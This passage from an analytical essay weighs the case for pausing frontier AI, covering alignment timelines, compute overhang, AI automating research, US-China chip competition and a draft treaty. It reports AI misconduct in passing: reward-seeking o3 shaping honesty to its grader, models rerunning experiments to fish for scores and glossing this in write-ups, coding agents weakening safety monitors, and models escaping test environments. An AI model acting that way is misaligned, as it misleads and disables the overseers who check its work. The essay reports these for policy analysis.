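The evidence is weaker on whether that knowledge would soon lead to a solution. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while being graded. Punishing bad behaviour might only teach the model more about what the grader rewards. The study also covers a single training run and doesn't show how much of the tendency would survive safety training.

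### Learning by building

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave the best-known argument that a pause would make AI less safe. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, she argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought their theoretical work before such models existed was often wrong and had left behind unproductive ideas that still confused people. She also expected governments to require approval for safety research that might improve capabilities, slowing that research much as drug regulation slows medicine.

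Belrose and Amodei both think that people learn about safety from capable models. In 2023 that was a reason not to stop development, because the models researchers needed did not yet exist. Amodei thinks they exist now. If he is right, Belrose's argument is now much weaker against a short pause, but it still applies to a long one. Researchers would presumably study the most useful questions about existing models first, so the fifth year of a pause would probably teach them less than the first.

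She was also encouraged by how well developers had taught language models to behave, such as by refusing to make racist remarks. Other participants replied that this might produce AI that behaves well towards people who have power over it but has different aims, and the disagreement was never resolved. The o3 experiments partly support the critics, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader.

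Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an extra year or two is far too little. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long as the 60 or so years already spent on AI. If safety research needs 30 years and developers need two to build superhuman AI, a complete two-year halt cuts the shortfall from 28 years to 26. Lifland also expects the safety work to take many years, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed it up with AI.

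Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Amodei about the value of incomplete research. Amodei thinks the risk falls gradually as developers get better at training and inspecting their models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance, so a method that works on weaker systems but fails on a superintelligence would save nobody. They think a short pause is useful mostly if governments use it to negotiate a longer one.

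Researchers can see whether they are making progress on alignment, but no experiment can settle how long it will take. David Manheim, who supported a pause in the 2023 debate, concluded afterwards that participants differed mostly in their predictions and very little in their values. Those optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he hoped new evidence would bring the two sides together.

### What builds up during a pause

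Another objection is the compute overhang, which might turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. The argument has four steps:

1. During a halt on large training runs, chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. Companies cannot yet use these for a larger run, so the unused potential grows.
3. When the halt ends, they use it all at once.
4. The next model is then far more capable than the last, and researchers never get to test the models that would have come in between.

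Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that chip sales were growing at about this rate. Call today's stock and today's largest training run 100 each, and assume the largest run normally grows in step with the stock. The table shows what happens under different two-year policies.

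| Policy | Chip stock after two years | Largest run just before the policy ends | Largest run just after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 625 | 625 | 625 | None |
| Halt on larger runs, lifted at once | 625 | 100 | 625 | 6.25-fold |
| The same halt, lifted in stages | 625 | 100 | 158 | 1.6-fold |
| Slowdown, with runs growing 1.25-fold a year | 625 | 156 | 625 | 4-fold |
| Halt on larger runs and on growth in the chip stock | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

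Without restrictions, the largest training run would grow about 1.6-fold every six months, so lifting the halt in stages of that size would keep each increase no larger than usual. A slowdown also creates an overhang if companies keep buying chips as fast as before. Freezing the chip stock avoids the jump in hardware because companies would have no extra chips to use when the halt ends.

Methods would also keep improving during a halt, since limits on chips don't stop people from having ideas. This also makes it harder to write a legal limit that lasts. Suppose methods normally make each operation three times as effective every year, but only 1.5 times as effective during a halt because researchers can't test ideas at full scale. After two years, hardware and methods together would make the first new run about 14 times as effective as the last one before the halt (6.25 × 2.25). Without a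 halt, runs would have become about 56 times as effective by then (6.25 × 9). Once normal growth resumed, developers would need about eight months to reach that level.

In this example, a two-year halt that covers only training runs delays AI by about eight months, and progress then resumes with a large jump. If the halt also froze the chip stock, the delay would be about 19 months and the jump would be only 2.25-fold, all from better methods.

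The overhang could be smaller than this. Companies that can't train larger models might order fewer chips, although they would still need many to serve customers. Developers have also made much bigger jumps without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, though OpenAI released a model in between. But a sixfold jump would be more worrying if it took AI from assisting researchers to replacing them.

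An overhang is therefore a good reason to limit chips or plan a gradual exit, but not to oppose every pause. A gradual exit could be politically difficult. Belrose expected that once countries outside a pause began to catch up, there would be pressure to lift it quickly. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought an indefinite pause would either need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it or collapse and release the whole overhang.

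### How much AI research AI can already do

The best time for a pause depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

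OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. In October, its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

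EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents and choosing them better. The researchers do find the agents useful, though. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

In a harder test, Epoch AI examined whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The human method, which neither model had seen, lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

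Neither model's method came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Newer models, which had apparently memorised the human paper during training, scored higher but still could not match it.

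These results are compatible with OpenAI's figures, because an agent that is bad at inventing methods can still make inventive people much faster. At OpenAI, people chose the tasks, while Epoch AI's models had to find an idea, test it and judge honestly whether it worked. Epoch AI's experiment covered only one human method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

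The AI Futures Project drew a more alarming conclusion from other evidence. METR, the evaluation group, estimated this autumn that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

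They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, limited to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

These forecasts depend heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and the group has been wrong in both directions. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November 2026 they thought their newer forecasts had been too slow. Full automation in 2027 is a serious possibility, but Epoch AI's test is a reason to doubt that it is only a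 few months away.

### Pausing before or during automated research

Supporters of a late pause want to stop when each month of delay would produce the most safety research, which could be when AI does most of that research itself. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and then plans to pause and use its lead over competitors to work on alignment before continuing. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month.

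A month's lead might still be valuable. If AI made safety research ten times faster, a month would produce ten months' worth of results. But people would have to check those results. If checking a piece of research takes half as long as doing it without AI, the whole process can be at most twice as fast, however quickly the AI works. The month would then produce at most two months' worth of research.

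Current models need that much checking or more. Owen and Bye could not take any of the submissions at face value. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If later models are as reward-seeking as the late version of o3, they may produce safety research that gets a good grade whether or not it is right. A late pause would therefore depend on AI for the research needed to show whether it is reliable.

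Someone also has to recognize the right moment to pause. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop, because slowing down doesn't avert the danger. The comparison assumes that stopping is possible and that there is an edge nearby, which opponents of a pause dispute. But it is a good argument against planning to stop at the last moment, since that requires seeing the edge.

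The main argument against an early pause is that it might leave less room to pause later, when people will need to. This is a real problem for a company acting alone, because pausing for two months now would cut a three-month lead to one month. But a lead saved for later loses some of its value too. If research at every company speeds up fourfold, rivals can make three months' worth of progress at today's pace in about three weeks. The lead would last longer only if the leading company automated its research well before the others.

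A coordinated pause avoids this problem, because if all the leading companies stop for two months, the leader keeps its three-month lead, and they can stop again later. An early pause could also make a later one easier, because companies and inspectors would learn how to run a pause. Anthropic has experimented with a short delay before using new models for research, which Lifland values partly as practice. But if a pause ended without any visible danger, governments might be reluctant to agree to another.

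On balance, the evidence favours slowing down early if the leading companies can act together. Researchers already have a backlog of things to study, and people still do enough of the research to judge its quality. A single company may do better to save most of its lead for later, although a lead of under a month would achieve little whenever it was used.

The choice may also disappear soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, Paul Christiano predicted that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If Christiano is right, people who planned to pause just before AI became dangerous should now want to pause too.

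## Would a pause leave AI development to a limited set of countries?

If the United States and its allies paused without China, China would catch up, and it might well pull ahead if the pause lasted more than a year or so. A pause that China joined would avoid this, but it could leave the United States and China in control of the technology. The two countries already hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power.

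People often confuse two arguments about how a pause would affect which countries develop frontier AI. One is that if only willing countries paused, those that refused, usually meaning China, would take the lead. The other is that if every country paused, the few that can already build frontier AI would remain the only ones able to. A treaty between the United States and China would answer the first argument but strengthen the second.

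### The overtaking argument

Donald Trump said on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). According to Constantin, he puts the American lead over China at about a year. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Some commentators, such as Leavy in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), object even to a slowdown.

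Dario Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. In September he warned of "grave danger for the United States and the world" if China took the lead. He expected Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thought they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage and explains that Amodei's plan therefore lets democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead. In November Amodei gave "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. His others were AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

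The argument has four premises:

1. Other countries, above all China, will not stop.
2. They can keep advancing at the frontier without the current leaders.
3. They would gain a lasting lead.
4. That lead would be worse than the risk the pause avoids.

### Has China refused to slow down?

China's government has rejected a slowdown on American terms. Xinhua reported that on 14 September the foreign ministry dismissed the company heads' calls as fear-mongering. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

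The ministry was treating one businessman's essay as American policy, but there were things in the essay for it to object to. Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which from Beijing looks like asking China to agree to stay second.

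Chinese state media made that objection at length. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times article, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua predicting that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants only the others to do so. Such articles are good evidence of the case the government wants people to hear, though not of what Chinese officials privately believe.

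Senior Chinese scientists made a more careful case in Hong Kong on 2 December, at a forum organised by three universities from Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", and would restrict only systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces, not a few company heads, should determine the speed of development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays these remarks from a South China Morning Post report of 3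 December.

Xinhua covered the same forum without mentioning a slowdown. It quoted Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. Shum wanted detailed legal rules and clear responsibilities.

Gao's exception covers much of what Amodei fears. It would apply to an AI that changes its own objectives or builds a successor with different ones. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that the companies behind leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set. If so, a rule that applies only to systems that have exceeded their design could take effect too late.

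Other Chinese scientists have supported firm limits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Someone can support a red line like this, which limits particular abilities, while opposing any general slowdown.

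China's government also worries about AI for reasons of its own. In an essay published the same weekend as Amodei's, the minister of state security named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government so concerned with control has an obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month produced an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the visit, the Chinese ambassador Xie Feng called in an interview for "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

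Analysts disagree about how firm China's refusal is. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) notes that Beijing was meanwhile updating its own framework of AI risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suspects that the refusal reflects the state of relations with Washington and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He says so in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

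The first premise is therefore true of a pause in which China is expected to stay in second place. Whether China would accept equal limits is unknown, and Trump has shown little interest in offering them.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The overtaking argument is strongest if China is trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can. Several analysts doubt that it is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing to build it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that August that China was more interested in putting existing AI to use. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published the same month, supports their view. Its main numerical targets are for adoption, including AI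 agents and devices in more than 90% of the relevant uses by 2030.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is human-level AI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first "wins" mostly to American policymakers and think tanks, but some Chinese executives evidently want to build it too.

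If the Chinese government's priorities prevail, an American pause would shrink the US lead less than Trump fears, because Chinese companies would put more of their chips into serving customers. But the doubts about China's pursuit of superintelligence date from a period when it was following the United States. A country that mostly copies the leader can get close to superintelligence without its own plan to build it. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would catch up anyway, and their government would then have to decide whether to go further.

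### How large is the American lead?

Trump's estimate of a year is hard to check. The most quoted statistic, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, measures performance rather than time, and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7%. According to Fudan University's summary of the index, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. But the United States produced more top models in 2024, with 40 to China's 15.

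The 2025 edition of the index measured the gap with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure uses the same method, 2.7% of a rating near 1,500 is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead in answering ordinary questions, and it is weak evidence of which model is better at AI research or at working alone for days. Those abilities matter more for the argument about superintelligence.

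The American lead over China may be larger than public models suggest. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the models that broke out of their test environments this year were powerful and unreleased. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the true gap could be a few months or more than a year.

### Could China keep advancing alone?

China has enough chips to continue AI development, though far fewer than the United States. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, uses Epoch AI estimates to give each region's share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on the chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Multiplying each share by that total gives a rough amount for each region.

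| | Share of AI computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 15 million |
| China | 15% | 3 million |
| European Union | under 5% | under 1 million |
| Everyone else | 5% | 1 million |

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would need about 145,000 of these chips for 100 days. China has around twenty times that many. It could keep training large models throughout an American pause, even if its researchers had to share the chips with hundreds of millions of users.

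Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and foreign governments could cut off that access. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that these companies will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the figures in the table count chips by location, they exclude these rented chips, and about a quarter of the computing power available to China is in other countries.

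### What export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. China's own chip industry has grown under these restrictions. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34%, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips now make up more than half of the market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models.

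Huawei is further behind Nvidia than its market share within China can suggest. Total computing power depends on how fast each chip is and how many a company can make, and Huawei is behind on both. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and find that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand production.

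Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the main obstacle to catching up.

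American export policy has been less consistent than official rhetoric about winning the AI race. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the more capable H200, this time for a 25% share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, argues that such deal-making is displacing a policy on technological competition. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China seems to agree, since its officials reportedly planned to limit purchases.

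If a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Trump and Amodei say, selling China the chips makes little sense. A government that wanted to pause could do a lot to protect its lead by stopping those sales and cutting off remote access.

### How much do Chinese models depend on American ones?

Developers who are behind can save a lot of work by copying. One method is distillation, in which they put many questions to a strong model and train their own model on its answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of aggressively distilling Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless. Public evidence doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

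Followers also learn which ideas work. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, and showed that a model could solve harder problems by writing out a long chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the training method, so DeepSeek's engineers had to work it out themselves, but they already knew that the approach could work. DeepSeek published its own version, R1, four months after o1's release, and briefly matched the leading American model.

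DeepSeek's paper then helped developers everywhere, including in the United States, so American and Chinese developers depend on each other's work. JPMorgan wrote that open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 "landed close to the US capability frontier" this summer. Distillation alone probably doesn't explain that. Companies that can build such models would continue to improve them without American help, though probably more slowly, because they would run out of American models' answers to copy and have to test more ideas that fail.

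How much more slowly matters a lot. Suppose the United States leads by 12 months, as Trump thinks, and stops completely while China continues. The remaining lead is

12 months − length of the pause × (China's speed as a share of its normal speed).

| China's speed during the pause | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months ahead | Level | 12 months behind |
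| Two-thirds | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| One-third | 10 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead |

If the lead is really six months, every entry moves six months in China's favour, and a one-year pause would leave the United States two months behind if China advanced at two-thirds speed. China would probably slow down as it caught up, because it would have less to copy.

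The table shows a problem with Amodei's plan. He hopes that slowing down will give alignment research another year or two, but he would slow down only by as much as the lead over China. With a one-year lead, he could
 delay for two years only if China also slowed down or export controls slowed it.

### Would a Chinese lead last?

If current shares held, American companies would have about five times China's computing power when they resumed development. If they then advanced one and a half times as fast as their Chinese rivals, they would make up a four-month deficit in eight months and a twelve-month deficit in two years. They could also copy Chinese discoveries and download Chinese open-weight models. A lead in AI has been easy to lose since early 2025, when American and Chinese models began trading places at the top of the rankings.

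Recursive self-improvement could change that. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a country might use it to develop weapons or cyberattacks that its rivals could not match. The premise about a lasting lead is most plausible in this case.

A race is also most dangerous in this case, because people would have the least time to check each new system. Bauschard notices a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. If nobody can control such a system, it matters less which country built it.

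### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the risk?

Bauschard, who comes from competitive debating, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that leading in AI doesn't necessarily mean dominating other countries. A lead could mean better benchmark results, better cyber defences or more robots in factories, and different countries may be ahead in each. To field drones, a country with a better model still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. A lead would threaten democracies only if it were in something useful in war and large enough to defeat their countermeasures.

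He also thinks that racing could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent. Almost all AI computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so an invasion might stop AI progress in both the United States and China, but it would also do terrible harm.

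Invented numbers may help illustrate the fourth premise, which compares two risks. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction. Suppose also that an American pause would lower the risk to 6% if the United States kept its lead, but raise it to 12% if China overtook it, because China would be less careful. If China overtakes with probability *q*, the risk with a pause is 6% + 6% × *q*, which is below 10% whenever *q* is below two-thirds.

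Now suppose that a Chinese lead has an even chance of ending in military domination, and that domination would be a tenth as bad as extinction. That adds the equivalent of five percentage points of extinction risk if China overtakes, and the pause is worthwhile only if *q* is below 36%. If domination were half as bad as extinction, *q* would need to be below about 13%.

The comparison depends on how bad domination would be, how much more careless Chinese companies are, and how long the pause lasts. Amodei asserts that Chinese projects would take more risks, but his company, Anthropic, competes with those projects and so has an incentive to believe this. The year's worst known incidents happened in American and British tests, with American models. That could be because the most capable models are American, or because American and British organisations disclose more. Still, the incidents give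 little support to the idea that American companies have the problem under control.

The United States would probably stay ahead if it paused for a short time, perhaps six months, and also restricted chips and remote access. The argument that China would overtake it is persuasive against a unilateral pause of two years or more, but weak against a pause that China also observes, which is what most of the campaigners want.

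Export controls widen the American lead over China, which lets Americans slow down alone for longer. But they also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because they persuade Beijing that talk of safety is a cover for containment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The News International, says Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation while withholding computing power. Goldstein and Salib conclude that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington needs a threat it can use to bargain for limits on both countries. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, which may require him to say when they would end.

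### The lock-out argument

Frontier AI development is already limited to very few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the number at "a handful", with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that these two countries account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used in frontier training (Poleg divides international projects equally among the countries involved). More than 190 other countries share a tenth of the world's AI chips.

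Many governments could afford the chips for one training run. The 145,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would cost a little over $4 billion at about $30,000 each. Few governments could afford everything else they would need, including thousands of failed experiments, salaries that match what American companies can offer researchers, and enough chips to serve customers afterwards. They would also depend on a supply of chips that one foundry manufactures and the American government can restrict.

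The United States has tried to formally limit which countries have easy access to advanced AI chips, though not as part of a pause. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, most countries faced a cap, and China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. India, Israel and Poland were in the middle tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought its replacement should keep some form of tiers, but treat those three countries better and make more use of chips as leverage.

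### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who fear that a pause would lock some countries out of AI development often compare it to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which countries began signing in 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-armed only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

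The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is arguably a success. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the treaty is also unequal, which is why India refused to join and later built its own bomb. The recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. A pause that let the United States and China keep their frontier models while forbidding other countries to build any would invite the same complaint.

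The treaty's bargain is harder to reproduce for AI. A country can run nuclear power stations without having a bomb, so the treaty could separate the benefit from the danger. With AI, the same model may design medicines and plan cyber-attacks. Countries that gave up building frontier models would also depend on access to models built elsewhere, and a foreign government can withdraw that access. For example, in the summer of 2026, American export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models.

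The two superpowers may not remember the nuclear period in the same way either. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a column on the website QOSHE, an American describes discussing AI with Chinese experts in Beijing. When the American mentioned that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to start working together on nuclear weapons, a Chinese participant replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

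### What other countries want

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier industry to match the leaders', mostly want to avoid depending on either leader. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant American cloud companies). According to Constantin, the European Union called for global rules on AI shortly before Trump met Xi. Rules agreed by everyone would give Europe a say in AI that it doesn't get from its share of the chips.

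Developing countries have pressed mainly for access. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping them build AI capacity. China has continued to court them and is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organisation. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to drive "shared prosperity" in all countries (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms*), and China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told a UN meeting that he hoped all parties would help bridge the "AI divides". Xin Qiang of Fudan University says governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

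China conveniently speaks for the excluded countries while owning three times as many AI chips as the whole European Union, and a deal with the United States would put it in the privileged group. Still, its open-weight models help poorer countries because anyone can download and adapt them. A pause agreement might have to restrict the release of new ones, since nobody can recall a published model, and that would remove the cheapest way to get advanced AI for countries that cannot train their own.

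People in these countries also have a reason to support a pause. Extinction would kill them too, but they have no vote on what American or Chinese companies build and will probably receive a smaller share of the profits. In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence and put economic pressure on countries that refused to join. Such a coalition would have some leverage because the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands and much of the memory those chips use comes from South Korea.

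### What a pause would add

How far a pause shuts countries out depends on what it limits.

| Design | Who could still build up to today's frontier | Effect on countries that are behind |
|---|---|---|
| One capability ceiling for everyone | Anyone with the chips and skills | They can catch up while the leaders wait |
| Freeze on the number of AI chips | Mostly the United States and China | Their small share of the chips becomes permanent |
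| Licences for existing frontier companies only | A few companies in a few countries | They depend on access to foreign models |
| No pause, with current export controls | Mostly the United States and China | The frontier keeps moving away from them |

A single limit on how capable AI models can be would be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would apply equally to everyone. If a French company were 18 months behind the best American model, it could catch up during an 18-month pause. Without a pause, it would have to improve its models faster than companies with many times its resources.

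A freeze on chips would prevent the sudden jump that can follow a pause on training alone, but it would hold the American share of computing power at 75% and Africa's at almost nothing. Negotiators could let countries with few chips keep buying more, up to a limit, but this would complicate the agreement and add sites to inspect.

The end of a pause would matter as much as its design. Once a shared limit on AI development was lifted, the countries with the most chips would pull ahead again. A country that had just caught up would therefore want to keep the limit, while American and Chinese companies would want it lifted early.

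## What would a binding pause require, and could it be checked?

Governments could probably check a pause on the largest training runs now, because a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is very hard to hide. Checking a ten-year pause would be much harder. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites unless the pause also restricted research.

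The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet and call their numbers best guesses, but they settle practical questions that most calls for a pause leave open.

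### Defining what is forbidden

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty's working limits are set on the number of operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

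| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
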